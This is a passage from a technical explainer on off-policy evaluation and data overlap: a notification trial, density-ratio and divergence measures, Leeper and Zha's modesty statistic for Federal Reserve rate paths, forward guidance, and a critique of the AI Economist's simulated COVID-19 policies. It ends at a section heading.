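
Nobody followed the proposed policies, so Wei has to calculate d(s) with a small simulator, a table of transition probabilities fitted to the trial data. The action ratios are exact because the researchers set the action probabilities, but the state ratios depend on the fitted table. Some of the 54 combinations are rare, so Wei pulls their estimates toward the overall averages.

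Wei's estimator also includes a model of future rewards and uses the weights to correct that model's errors. In simulations, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 92% to 96% of trials when either the weights or the reward model was right, and in none when both were wrong. In the real data, both parts use the same 18 states, so both can be wrong if those states omit something important.

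How long a process takes to first reach some event, such as a user going a week without opening the app, depends on the path the process follows. Chen and colleagues point out that this time cannot be determined from the frequencies of states and actions. An analyst could expand the state to include the number of days since the user's last visit, but that would spread the same observations over more states.

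### How much better could the notifications be?

Wei learned a rule from the first 100 users, evaluated it on the next five, learned a new rule from all 105, and continued in this way. The result is an average over many similar rules, each of which chose notifications according to the user's state.

A policy's score is the discounted number of evenings on which a user opens the app within the hour. With γ = 0.7, the evenings' weights add up to 3.33, so multiplying a score by 0.3 converts it into a share of evenings. The randomized policy scored 0.259, or 7.8% of evenings. The learned rules improved the score by an estimated 0.095 (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.167), or 2.9 percentage points. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the improvement was 0.035, or about one percentage point.

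That bound is above zero, but it depends on modeling choices:

| Analysis | Improvement | One-sided lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis: three-day history, days 15–30 | 0.095 | 0.035 |
| State with only the previous day's history | 0.047 | −0.033 |
| Days 8–30 | 0.141 | 0.079 |
| Days 21–30 | 0.049 | −0.001 |

With the shorter history, the data no longer show that the learned rules are better than random notifications. The longer history may help predict who will respond, or the difference may be partly chance. The improvement also shrinks as the analysis moves later in the month. If users' responses and the mix of states stayed the same, the choice of days should make little difference, so this pattern casts some doubt on those assumptions.

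Discount factors of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 gave improvements of 0.043, 0.095 and 0.181. Much of this increase occurs simply because a higher discount factor increases the evenings' total weight. Converted into shares of evenings, the improvements are about 2.2, 2.9 and 3.6 percentage points.

The order of the participants matters because the rules use data from earlier participants. Across 50 random orders, the median improvement was 0.130, and the lower bound was above zero in 49 of them. This is fairly good evidence that some rule beats the randomized policy within the main model. The results give little evidence about which rule is best, and Wei warns against reading them as a recommendation for a particular rule.

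The randomized policy is also easy to beat, since it sends nothing on 40% of evenings. Bell and colleagues' figures imply that users opened the app on 9.0% of evenings overall. If they kept responding the same way, sending a notification every evening would raise that to 12.2–13.1%. Some or all of the learned rules' advantage could therefore come from sending more notifications rather than from choosing the right moment.

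More openings in the hour after a message may not mean that people keep using the app for longer. The trial had two other groups, one with no notifications and one with the standard message every day at 11 a.m. The median time until users stopped opening the app for a week was 7 days without notifications and 11 days in both the standard and randomized groups. The difference could easily have arisen by chance, although the trial recruited too few people to test it properly.

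### From Mahalanobis distance to usable data

The effective share also gives the Mahalanobis distance a practical meaning. Suppose the states in the data follow a normal distribution, and a policy shifts their mean without changing their covariance. Let D be the Mahalanobis distance between the old and new means. Nielsen and Okamura (2022) show in *On the f-divergences between densities of a multivariate location or scale family* that many measures of difference between the two distributions, including total variation distance, then depend only on D and increase with it. For any number of variables, the problem reduces to comparing two normal distributions with variance 1, one centered at 0 and the other at D.

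The density ratio at a point x is then exp(Dx − D²/2). The average of its square over the data is exp(D²), so the effective share is exp(−D²).

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the states that the proposed policy produces. Here the logarithm is Dx − D²/2 and the average of x is D, so the divergence is D² − D²/2 = D²/2.

| Mahalanobis distance D | Total variation distance | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Effective share | Observations needed for an effective sample of 100 |
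|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 37% | 272 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 2 | 1.8% | 5,460 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 4.5 | 0.01% | 810,000 |

In the earlier tax example, the proposal with a 55% rate and a $22,000 transfer was at a Mahalanobis distance of 2.8 from the average year. If a policy moved the average year to that point without changing the scatter around it, the effective share would be about 0.03%, so each effective observation would require about 3,000 years of data.

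The effective sample size calculated from a real sample is never less than 1, so it can hide how small the true value is. With 349 observations, it cannot fall below about 0.3% of the sample, even if the true share is 0.01%. The sample probably contains none of the observations that would have the largest weights.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence can also make a problem look milder than it is. *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) uses the inequality exp(KL) ≤ 1 + χ², which implies that the effective share is at most exp(−KL). At D = 3 that upper limit is 1.1%, about 90 times the true share.

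The table does not apply if the policy changes the spread of the states, but Sanz-Alonso and Wang's formula still does. If a policy doubles the variance of a single normally distributed variable without changing its mean, the total variation distance is only 0.17 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence 0.15, but χ² is infinite. The new policy produces extreme states so much more often that the average squared weight is infinite. A policy that makes the economy more volatile can therefore be harder to evaluate than one that shifts its average.

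### A classifier as a density ratio

The states of a real economy rarely follow a known distribution. One way to estimate the density ratio without one is to train a classifier, a model that predicts which group a case belongs to. The analyst mixes equal numbers of observed states and states produced by the proposed policy, and the classifier estimates the probability c that a given state came from the policy. If p is the density of that state under the policy and q its density in the data, the correct answer is c = p/(p + q), so

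p/q = c/(1 − c)

In the earlier three-state economy, high unemployment had a probability of 0.1 in the data and 0.4 under policy A. An ideal classifier would assign it c = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which gives the correct density ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

The states for the proposed policy usually have to come from a simulator. Touati, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Divergence Regularization*, compare two policies without generating new states. They work with a quantity's discounted total from each starting point onward under the new policy. The quantity's average over the new policy's states and actions equals 1 − γ times the expected total at the start, where γ is the discount factor and the analyst has data on the starting states. They train a neural network to find the totals that best separate the two policies, using recorded transitions and the actions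 the new policy would choose next. The records still have to cover the situations the new policy leads to.

A classifier can tell two groups apart very well and still give a very inaccurate density ratio. For two normal distributions at D = 6, the true ratio at the center of the proposed distribution is exp(18), or about 66 million. A classifier that assigns a probability of 0.999 there is almost always right, but it implies a ratio of 999, which is too small by a factor of about 66,000. Raising the probability to its correct value would improve the usual training score by only 0.001 for such a case, so training does little to correct the error. Researchers call this the "density chasm" problem, and *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues, 2026) discusses it.

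If the two samples do not overlap, a flexible model can keep improving its training score by making its estimated ratios more and more extreme. Kitazawa (2024), in *Bounds on Lp Errors in Density Ratio Estimation via f-Divergence Loss Functions*, describes the usual remedy, which is to stop training when performance on separate data stops improving. This prevents the worst results but does not supply the missing observations. Kitazawa proves that, for a broad class of estimators, a lower limit on the root-mean-square error contains a term that grows exponentially with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In experiments with five variables and divergences from 1 to 14, this error rose steeply, while the average absolute error rose much less. The errors were therefore concentrated in a few very large ratios, which also dominate a weighted average.

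Newer methods divide a large gap between two distributions into smaller steps. An analyst could insert five distributions, centered at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, between two centered at 0 and 6, then estimate the density ratio between each pair of neighbors and multiply the six ratios. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) presents one of a group of methods that use a continuous path instead of separate steps.

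Each neighboring pair overlaps well, but Amalanshu and colleagues point out that the model for the first step still has to extrapolate. It learns from states around 0 and 1, and the analyst then needs its ratio for a state at 6, which neither of its training samples contains. Their method adds samples from the distribution where the analyst will use the ratio, and it reduced errors in some of their benchmarks.

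These methods can be very accurate in published tests. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) tests its method on normal distributions with 40 to 160 variables. At a mutual information (a Kullback–Leibler divergence between correlated and independent variables) of 30, its estimate had a mean squared error of 0.18. But Amalanshu and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee such accuracy for every distribution without an enormous sample. With 10,000 observations and a divergence of 30, a 99% confidence interval that is valid for all distributions would be at least 11.6 wide in at least 92% of samples, even if the analyst knew both densities in the ratio exactly.

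These findings are compatible because the logarithm of the ratio between two normal densities is a quadratic function, so a method can do well by learning a simple pattern and extending it. A good result on artificial normal data doesn't test the assumption that the states under a new economic policy follow an equally simple pattern.

A classifier is more reliable as a warning than as a source of weights. With equal numbers from both groups, the best possible accuracy is (1 + total variation distance)/2, so if a classifier correctly labels 90% of a large set of new cases, the total variation distance is at least about 0.8. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) replaces p/q with the ratio of p to an equal mixture of p and q. This ratio is twice the classifier's probability that a case came from p, so it never exceeds 2. In a test with normal distributions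 whose means were 8 apart, estimates based on p/q badly understated the separation, while those based on the mixture were almost exactly right. The mixture ratio shows when a policy leads to situations the data don't cover, but it doesn't supply the missing observations.

Another easy check is to plot the estimated log ratios for both groups. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) recommends this because the values become extreme when the groups share little support.

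### When there is no overlap at all

Once two distributions have no values in common, their total variation distance is 1 and cannot increase further. The *Wasserstein distance* continues to grow. It is the smallest average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

| Range under the proposed policy | Total variation distance | Kullback–Leibler divergence and χ² | Wasserstein distance |
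|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 | Infinite | 0.5 |
| 1.1 to 2.1 | 1 | Infinite | 1.1 |
| 10 to 11 | 1 | Infinite | 10 |

Shifting every point by 1.1 turns the data into the distribution in the second row. No other rearrangement moves the points less on average, because their mean has to move by 1.1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence and χ² are infinite even in the first row, where half of the proposed distribution lies outside the data.

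The Wasserstein distance can bound how much an average outcome changes. If the outcome changes by at most 2 for each unit of distance, the average changes by at most 2.2 in the second row and 20 in the third. King and Zeng's theorem uses the same kind of assumption. Chen and colleagues note that methods based on moving probability work without shared support, but they do not produce density ratios, and so no weights for the observed cases.

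The distance also depends on the units and on how the analyst compares different variables. In Drink Less, the number of notifications per evening is a natural scale. Nobody in the randomized group received more than one at 8 p.m., so a policy of sending two and one of sending ten both have a total variation distance of 1 from the observed actions. Their Wasserstein distances are 1.4 and 9.4 notifications. Sending two is closer, but the trial contains no evidence on whether a second message would prompt people to open the app or to turn notifications off.

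## Interest-rate paths at the Federal Reserve: when is a policy change modest?

Wei's analysis of Drink Less assumed that a message had the same effect regardless of the rule used to send it. Central banks can't assume this about interest rates, because the effect of today's rate depends on what people expect the rate to be later. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas generalized this point into an objection, now known as the *Lucas critique*, to evaluating policies with models fitted to past data. People consider the policy they expect when they decide how much to spend or what prices to charge, so a relation estimated under one policy may not hold under another.

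Suppose output is 1% above normal for each percentage point by which money-supply growth exceeds expectations. Money growth averages 3% a year and varies at random, so people always expect 3%. An analyst will find that output was 1% above normal in years with 4% growth. But if the government commits to 4% growth every year, people will come to expect 4%, and output will return to normal. The data contain plenty of years with 4% growth, so an analyst who checked the range of past growth rates, or their overlap with the policy, would find no problem.

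The inequality for state distributions included a term, B, for changes in how people respond, but its value cannot be estimated from records of the old policy. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, look instead for interventions so ordinary that people would not think the policy had changed, so B should be close to zero.

### Two regimes that people cannot observe

Leeper and Zha begin with an invented economy in which monetary policy switches at random between two regimes. The money supply grows by 3.04% a year on average in the low-growth regime and by 13.08% in the high-growth regime. The low-growth regime lasts 30 years on average and the high-growth regime ten. Within a regime, money growth in month t is

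gₜ = μ + ρgₜ₋₁ + σεₜ

where μ, ρ and σ are the policy parameters and εₜ is a *policy shock*, a random departure from the rule with a standard deviation of 1. People know the parameters of both regimes but cannot observe which one is in force. They see only money growth, and use it to update the probability of each regime by Bayes' rule.

A policy adviser has a linear model of the low-growth regime and represents a proposed policy as a series of shocks in that model. The model predicts the *direct effect*, which is what the shocks would do if the regime never changed. In the full economy, the shocks may also convince people that the regime has changed, which leads them to set prices differently. Leeper and Zha call this the *expectations-formation effect*, and the adviser's model leaves it out.

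Repeated small shocks can change people's minds. Suppose, to simplify, that an ordinary month in the high-growth regime looks like a shock of 1 to somebody who believes in the low-growth regime. A shock of 2/3 is closer to 1 than to 0, so it is more likely under high growth, by a factor of exp[((2/3)² − (1/3)²)/2], or 1.18. One such month is weak evidence, but over 24 months the factor grows to about 55, enough to overturn odds of 49 to 1 in favor of the low-growth regime.

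### The modesty statistic

To judge whether a policy change is likely to shift beliefs, Leeper and Zha compare its direct effect with the effects that policy shocks normally have. Let Cₛ be the effect of a shock of 1 on some variable, such as output, s periods later. The *modesty statistic* for shocks ε₁, …, ε_K over K periods is

η = (C_{K−1}ε₁ + … + C₀ε_K) / √(C₀² + … + C²_{K−1})

The statistic divides the direct effect at the end of the K periods by the standard deviation of that effect when the shocks are random, as they were in the past. It is therefore a Mahalanobis distance for a single variable, counting only the variation that policy shocks cause. *Modest Policy Interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2002), an earlier version of the study, treats a policy change as modest if the statistic is below 2 in absolute value. The 2003 version is more cautious and requires that the statistic not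 be close to 2.

Suppose there are 16 periods and a shock has an effect of 1 in every period after it occurs. The denominator is √16 = 4. One shock of 3 standard deviations scores 3/4 = 0.75, while a shock of 0.6 standard deviations in every period scores 16 × 0.6/4 = 2.4. A shock of at least 3 standard deviations in either direction occurs in only about one period in 370, while one of at least 0.6 occurs in more than half of all periods. The small shocks still score higher because they all go in the same direction, whereas random shocks would largely cancel out over 16 periods.

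The repeated shocks also have a larger total, 9.6 compared with 3. When all the effects are equal, the score depends only on this total, so a single shock of 9.6 would also score 2.4. Leeper and Zha offer a fairer comparison between two sets of shocks that each total 32, one with a shock of 2/3 in each of 48 months and the other with a shock of 8 in each of four months. The table gives the effects after four years, in standard deviations of the direct effect.

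| Policy change | Modesty statistic, prices | Modesty statistic, output | Belief effect, prices | Belief effect, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 for 48 months | 4.53 | 3.45 | 0.86 | −3.50 |
| 8 for 4 months | 5.34 | 0.22 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| 1/3 for 48 months | 2.07 | 1.61 | 0.16 | −0.63 |
| 2/3 for 48 months, regimes closer together | 4.54 | 3.32 | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| 0.2 for 48 months, people already believe in high growth | 1.30 | 1.04 | 0.48 | −2.01 |

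Over 48 months of small shocks, the probability that people give to the low-growth regime falls from 0.98 to 0.04. The adviser's model predicts that output will be about 4% higher after four years, but the change in beliefs cancels almost all of this gain. The four huge shocks convince people even faster that the regime has changed, but people return to their earlier view once the shocks stop, and the adviser's model is nearly right after four years. Leeper and Zha conclude that a small but persistent change is more likely to make a linear model fail than a large but brief one. That conclusion depends on the horizon, because the brief shocks cause large errors in the first months.

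The statistic does not always rank the two policies this way. For prices, the brief shocks score higher, at 5.34, because they change the price level permanently, yet their effect on beliefs is negligible. The "regimes closer together" row is another false alarm. It uses parameters loosely based on American data, with average money growth of 6.4% in one regime and 9.4% in the other. With these parameters, the 48 months of shocks raise the price level by 19% without making people doubt that they are in the low-growth regime.

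The statistic can also miss a problem. In the last row, from the 2002 version, people start 98% sure of the high-growth regime, while the adviser assumes low growth. Shocks of 0.2 seem harmless, but they slowly shift people's beliefs back toward low growth. After four years people still think high growth is more likely, but the shift in their beliefs has moved output by two standard deviations. Leeper and Zha consider this situation unusual. An analyst can look for it by checking whether recent shocks would already have changed people's beliefs.

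### Holding the funds rate still, raising it and cutting it

Leeper and Zha then applied the statistic to the federal funds rate, the overnight interest rate that the Federal Reserve controls. They used a *vector autoregression*, a set of linear equations that predict each variable from past values of all of them. Their model covers output, consumer prices, unemployment, the money stock, commodity prices and the funds rate, and uses monthly data from January 1959 to September 1998. For each path of the funds rate, they calculated the policy shocks needed to produce it and the scores four years ahead.

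| Path of the funds rate | Output | Prices | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.20% for four years from September 1990 | −7.09 | −4.51 | 6.69 |
| Actual cuts, October 1990 to January 1991 | 0.10 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Increases instead, same months | −0.69 | −1.49 | 0.04 |
| 3% from February to May 1994 | 0.12 | 0.23 | −0.02 |
| Actual increases, same months | −0.28 | −0.53 | 0.07 |

The least modest path by far holds the interest rate constant at 8.20%. The Federal Reserve normally adjusts the rate as the economy changes, so holding it constant would have departed further and further from its usual rule. The shocks needed to hold it there average 1.5 standard deviations in the third year and more than 2 in the fourth. The statistic measures distance from the rule, and a large change in the rate can be close to the rule. In 1994, the rate rose by a full percentage point in four months, but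 no monthly shock exceeded 1.1 standard deviations, because most of the increase was the Federal Reserve's usual response to the economy.

Modest changes could still matter a good deal. In October 1990 the Federal Reserve's policy committee disagreed about whether recession or inflation was the greater danger. Leeper and Zha compared the actual interest-rate path, which reached 6.91% in January, with a tighter one that rose to 8.70% in October and 8.95% in November. The tighter path raised the predicted chance of a recession in 1991 from 27% to 53%, and the chance that inflation would stay below 5.5% in both 1992 and 1993 from 36% to 57%. With the actual rate increases of May to August 1994, the central forecast of inflation fell below 3% through 1997, but with a constant rate it drifted toward 3.5–4%.

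A modest score doesn't mean the forecast is accurate. Given the actual interest-rate path of 1990–91, the model's forecast put a substantial probability on inflation of more than 5.5% or 6% through 1993, but inflation fell to 3% by 1992. One outcome can't show whether those probabilities were wrong, and any error may be unrelated to beliefs about policy.

The 2002 version also checks whether people might already have changed their beliefs by January 1994. The shocks of the previous four years scored −1.96 for output, −1.76 for prices and 1.94 for unemployment. These scores fall within a strict cutoff of ±2, but they are close to it. In 2002 Leeper and Zha describe them as a warning that people may have come to believe in a tighter regime, but they still trust their 1994 forecasts, partly because the estimated effects of policy shocks had been stable over time. In 2003 they write that the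 same check provides "no warning signal".

### Promises of low interest rates

After the financial crisis, central banks relied more on *forward guidance*, or announcements about future policy. Standard economic models predict implausibly large effects from it. Harrison (2014), in *Estimating the effects of forward guidance in rational expectations models*, cites a calculation in which lowering the interest rate by four percentage points for eight quarters immediately raises annualized inflation by around 50%.

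Harrison suspected that people in these models would not regard such announcements as normal policy. To find out, he fitted a model with forward-looking households and firms to American data from 1984 to 2008. He then compared an announcement's joint effects on inflation and GDP in the first quarter with the effects that people in the model expect announcements to have. The test statistic is a squared Mahalanobis distance, d². With two variables, the p-value is exp(−d²/2), so the usual 5% cutoff corresponds to a distance of about 2.4.

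| Announcement at the start of 2009 | Quarters the announcement covers | p-value | Distance d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points below the forecast for one year | 4 | 0.73 | 0.8 |
| 0.125% for one year | 4 | 0.0008 | 3.8 |
| 0.125% for one year | 12 | 0.037 | 2.6 |
| 0.125% for two years | 8 | 0.00 | Too large to calculate from the rounded p-value |
| 0.125% for two years | 12 | 0.012 | 3.0 |
| 0.125% for three years | 12 | 0.00 | Too large to calculate from the rounded p-value |

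The two announcements of 0.125% for two years differ only in what happens afterwards. If the announcement covers eight quarters, the central bank then returns to its usual rule, inflation jumps by about 4 percentage points, and output peaks at around 6% above the forecast. If it covers 12 quarters, the bank can also signal slightly higher rates later on, and output peaks at only about 1% above the forecast. The two funds-rate paths are still very similar in the third year, but in the eight-quarter version the rate remains about 0.1 points below the forecast after ten years. As in Leeper and Zha's economy, a small difference can have large effects if it lasts, here because forward-looking households and firms respond to the whole future path of inflation-adjusted interest rates.

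When an announcement fails, Harrison can search for the closest funds-rate path that passes. For an announcement of three years of low rates, that path rises sharply in the twelfth quarter, and the predicted effects on growth and inflation become far more plausible.

The Federal Reserve kept the funds rate near 0.125% for more than four years, so a path that fails the test can still happen. But at its December 2008 meeting, the committee discussed signaling only that rates would probably stay low "for some time", which is much vaguer than the promises in the table. Harrison accepts that people may reasonably expect extraordinary actions in a crisis, but argues that a model fitted to normal times cannot reliably estimate the effects of those actions.

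### How plausible is a scenario?

Antolin-Diaz, Petrella and Rubio-Ramirez (2021), in *Structural scenario analysis with SVARs*, propose a measure of how unusual a whole scenario is. It is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio, and compares the forecast under the scenario with the forecast without it, according to a software manual on R-universe. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues apply their methods to forward guidance and to a test of how a recession would affect bank profits.

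This kind of measure can reverse the ranking of brief and persistent policies. If a scenario changes the average values of independent, normally distributed shocks but not their spread, the divergence is half the sum of the squared averages. In the example with 16 periods, the divergence is 3²/2 = 4.5 for the single shock and 16 × 0.6²/2 = 2.9 for the repeated ones, so the single shock is further from the data. Squaring gives large shocks more weight, while the modesty statistic adds up the shocks' effects, which accumulate if they all have the same sign. The divergence is a better guide to whether such shocks would ever occur, and the modesty statistic is a better guide to whether they would take the economy somewhere unusual.

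Plausibility also depends on what the analyst thinks caused the scenario. *Conditional projection methods for large-scale Bayesian VARs* (2026) measures how far the shocks needed to produce a moderate and a severe oil price path diverge from their usual distribution. If any combination of shocks may produce the path, the divergence is 6.5 for the moderate path and 11.2 for the severe one. If an oil price shock must produce it alone, the figures are 25.7 and 45.7, so even the moderate path then requires a larger divergence than the severe path does when any combination is allowed.

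The cause matters even more for a policy. An analyst who observes a high interest rate can infer that something, perhaps strong demand, led the central bank to raise it, but can't infer this from a high rate that the bank simply imposes. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) shows that treating an imposed rate as an observed one makes the average forecast wrong and the range around it too narrow, unless the rate did not respond to other shocks.

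### Combining past policy shocks

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, show how to avoid the Lucas critique without requiring policy changes to be modest. They prove that, under certain conditions, an analyst who knows the effects of enough different policy shocks can calculate the effects of a new rule without knowing the rest of the model.

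Suppose the central bank normally raises interest rates after an oil shock, and an analyst wants to know what would happen if it left them unchanged. Past data contain two kinds of policy shock. The figures are invented and in percentage points.

| Shock | Interest rate, this year | Interest rate, next year | Inflation, this year | Inflation, next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil shock under the usual rule | +1.0 | +0.5 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
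| Temporary policy shock | +1.0 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Persistent policy shock | +1.0 | +1.0 | −0.6 | −0.5 |

Subtracting half of each policy shock from the oil shock leaves the interest rate unchanged in both years. Inflation is then 2.0 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 2.4 points higher this year and 1.0 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.3 points higher next year. If people care only about the interest-rate path they expect, it doesn't matter to them whether a new rule or a combination of shocks produces it.

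With only the temporary shock, the analyst could use an older method from Christopher Sims and Tao Zha and cancel each year's rate increase with a new surprise. This gives 2.2 points for this year and 1.2 for next year. The first figure is too low because people still expect a rate increase next year, which holds inflation down. The analyst can use Leeper and Zha's test to judge when the surprises are small enough to ignore this problem. McKay and Wolf avoid it by applying all the shocks at the start, so that people expect the whole new path.

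One condition is that the economy outside the central bank is linear, so doubling a shock exactly doubles its effect, in good times and bad. McKay and Wolf consider this assumption reasonable for policies that stabilize the economy in different ways, but not for a new inflation target, which would change the economy's long-run average. Leeper and Zha's two-regime economy also violates the condition, because beliefs about the regime don't change in proportion to the shocks.

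The policy must also affect people only through the interest rates they expect. This condition fails if people use the central bank's decisions to guess what it knows about the economy. An unexpected cut might then frighten businesses instead of encouraging them.

Finally, the data must contain enough kinds of shock. Matching every possible interest-rate path over 20 quarters would take 20 shocks, each with a different effect on rates. McKay and Wolf had two. The shock from Christina and David Romer's work moves rates fairly briefly, and the one from Mark Gertler and Peter Karadi's moves them more gradually. McKay and Wolf chose the combination that came closest to each new rule and reported the remaining gap, which they call the implementation error.

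They used this method to ask how the economy would respond to a shock to investment technology under several policy rules. Combinations of the two policy shocks matched a nominal GDP target very accurately. They also came close to a rule that sets the rate from inflation and output, except for a couple of quarters soon after the investment shock. They could not match a constant interest rate, because rates still fell too much under the best combination. The method worked this well partly because the investment shock was short-lived and required only short-lived changes in interest rates.

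The implementation error is also a distance measure, similar to the distance to the convex hull. However, a point in the hull is a weighted average of observations, whereas McKay and Wolf can multiply a shock by any number, positive or negative. A rise of 50 percentage points with the same shape as a past rise of half a point therefore has an error of zero. The error shows whether the data contain the right shape of path, but it can't show that a path is too large, because the method assumes the economy is linear. An analyst who doubts that the economy is linear over such a range still needs a measure like the modesty statistic.

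Persistent changes are difficult for this method too. Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026) conclude in *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals* that existing evidence, mostly from shocks to short-term interest rates, is enough to evaluate changes in near-term policy. For more persistent changes, an analyst needs a structural model to extrapolate from the estimated effects. In a presentation, Wolf calls extrapolation the "residual role" of such models and applies the approach to the interaction of fiscal and monetary policy.

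In *Oil Supply Shocks and Monetary Policy*, a work in progress, Calderon (2026) uses six monetary policy shocks to study a constant interest rate, strict inflation targeting and a rule that balances inflation against employment. Calderon finds that the economy's response to an oil supply shock hardly depends on the rule if the central bank follows it for only a short time. These short-lived policy changes, which are the easiest to evaluate, may therefore also have the least effect on how the economy responds to oil shocks.

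## The AI Economist's pandemic policies: checking actions and states against the data

In the Federal Reserve studies, economists picked a few interest-rate paths and asked how unusual each one was. A computer can instead search a simulator for the policy with the best predicted result, but nothing in the search keeps that policy close to the data. Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) ran such a search for the American response to COVID-19 in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a computer repeatedly tries a policy in a simulator and adjusts the policy's parameters to increase a reward. Their study extends the AI Economist, a Salesforce project that had earlier designed income taxes for small simulated economies.

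### Fifty-one state governments and a federal planner

The simulation's 51 local actors are the governments of the 50 states and Washington, D.C. Each chooses a *stringency level* from 1 to 10, which summarizes how tightly it restricts schools, businesses, gatherings and travel. It can change this level at most once every 28 days. A federal planner chooses a daily payment to every resident, from $0 to about $55, and revises it every 90 days.

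The simulator runs in one-day steps from March 22, 2020. It divides each territory's population into susceptible, infected, recovered and vaccinated. Transmission depends linearly on the stringency level 29 days earlier, and unemployment depends on past changes in stringency. The researchers fitted these relationships to data through November 2020, used December data to tune the fit, and compared policies up to April 30, 2021 (day 404).

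Every actor maximizes a weighted average of a health index, based on deaths, and an economic index, based on output. Trott and colleagues inferred the weights by assuming that each government's real choices were the best by its own standards.

The learned policies imposed tougher restrictions at the start than the real governments did, and relaxed them sooner. In the simulation, they led to higher average unemployment, considerably fewer deaths and a 4.7% gain in federal welfare. Welfare also rose for 33 of the 51 local actors. With the real policies as input, the simulator accounted for 80% of the variation in unemployment and 39% of the variation in deaths in 2020. It accounted for 54% and 35% in the first four months of 2021, which were not used in the fit.

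Those figures are evidence about forecasts under the observed policy. Trott and colleagues report no overlap or support check for the learned policies. The checks below are new, rough calculations from their published figures and records of state governments' actions.

### Were the subsidies in range?

Trott and colleagues report the totals in this table. The other columns assume 330 million residents and payments spread over 404 days.

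| Policy | Total subsidies | Per person | Per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | $630 billion | $1,900 | $4.70 |
| Main learned policy | $35 billion | $110 | $0.26 |
| Learned policy with a higher federal priority on health | $4.4 trillion | $13,300 | $33 |

The third policy comes from a run that quadrupled the federal planner's weight on health relative to the economy. Its total is seven times the actual amount and clearly outside the range of the data, while $35 billion lies between zero and the actual amount. Measuring the daily payment instead of the total changes the answer. In spring 2020 the government sent most adults up to $1,200 at once, more than 20 times the planner's daily maximum, so there is a precedent for paying $33 on one day, but not for paying it every day for more than a year.

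The range matters less than it seems to, because Trott and colleagues assumed how state governments respond to subsidies instead of estimating it, and they describe it as a modeling assumption. If x is a territory's output, including subsidies, as a share of its normal output, its economic index before rescaling is 2 − 1/x. The whole response to subsidies arises because this curve flattens as x rises. Suppose closing more businesses would reduce x from 0.9 to 0.8, lowering the index by 0.139. The maximum subsidy adds roughly 0.3 to x, so the same closures then reduce x from 1.2 to 1.1, and the index falls by only 0.076. Because closures now lower the index by a little over half as much as before, the government chooses more of them.

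Data from 2020 could hardly have replaced the assumption. *Variation in US states' responses to COVID-19* (Hallas, Hatibie and colleagues, 2020) leaves the CARES Act, the relief law of March 2020, out of its state-level measures because the law applied to the whole country. There was therefore no group of state governments without the payments to compare against. Hallas and colleagues also found that Republican-led states were more likely to offer little or no expanded access to income support, which suggests that politics affected how governments used federal money.

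The simulator also assumes that a subsidy always lowers the federal economic index because of the cost of borrowing, which helps explain why the main learned policy pays so little. A subsidy can benefit the federal planner only by making state governments stricter. An analyst who found that $35 billion was well within the range of the data would have learned almost nothing about whether cutting the payments was a good idea, because the data did not determine the effect of subsidies at any level.

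### Stringency at similar infection rates

Overlap requires that governments sometimes chose the same stringency level as the learned policy when infections were about as common. Hallas and colleagues, whose Oxford data Trott and colleagues used, describe what state governments did up to early December 2020. Most states reached a stringency of 50 out of 100 within the same couple of weeks in the spring, then diverged. Midwestern states averaged 92 days above 50, while states in the South, the next-lowest region, averaged 139. The strictest states stayed between 60 and 80. Many states kept their restrictions steady or loosened them while cases rose.

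The data cover early relaxation to some extent, since they include fairly low stringency at a range of infection rates. They cover the tougher start much less, because it falls in the weeks when most governments were acting alike. Stringency levels close to 100 are also rare or missing.

A comparable case should probably also come from a similar place. A Northeastern state that reopened as fast as a Midwestern one would have few earlier examples in its own region. The simulator gives each territory its own response to restrictions but pulls these responses toward a common pattern, so its forecast for a quick reopening in the Northeast depends partly on what happened in the Midwest.

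The data contain far fewer independent observations than daily records, because stringency and infections change little from one day to the next. The 253 days from March 22 to the end of November give almost 13,000 daily observations for 51 governments, but counting one observation every four weeks leaves about 460. Sorting these by ten stringency levels, five bands of infection and four regions would create 200 cells with an average of 2.3 observations each. Many cells would be empty because the governments acted alike in the spring.

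The infection rates depend partly on the model's assumptions. Trott and colleagues worked backward from deaths, assuming that 2% of infected people die and that infections last 14 days on average. At 300,000 deaths, this implies that 15 million people had recovered or died. The country had about 16 million confirmed cases by then, and testing had missed many infections. If the 2% is too high, the real infection rates were higher than those in the fitted data, and a check that matches observations by infection rate would use the wrong scale.

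Good overlap would not show that the restrictions caused the fall in transmission. Trott and colleagues chose the 29-day delay because it gave the strongest correlation between stringency and transmission, but people may also have stayed home on their own when the news was bad. They acknowledge that they have no counterfactual data to rule out a spurious correlation.

The 4.7% gain also depends on two policies much more extreme than the learned one. To put health and the economy on a common scale, the researchers ran the simulator with minimum stringency throughout, then with maximum stringency throughout, and scaled each index from 0 to 1 between the two results. Neither policy resembles anything that Hallas and colleagues recorded, so even if the learned policy stayed close to the data, the scale for measuring its success would depend on policies far from the data.

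### A policy that reacts to vaccination

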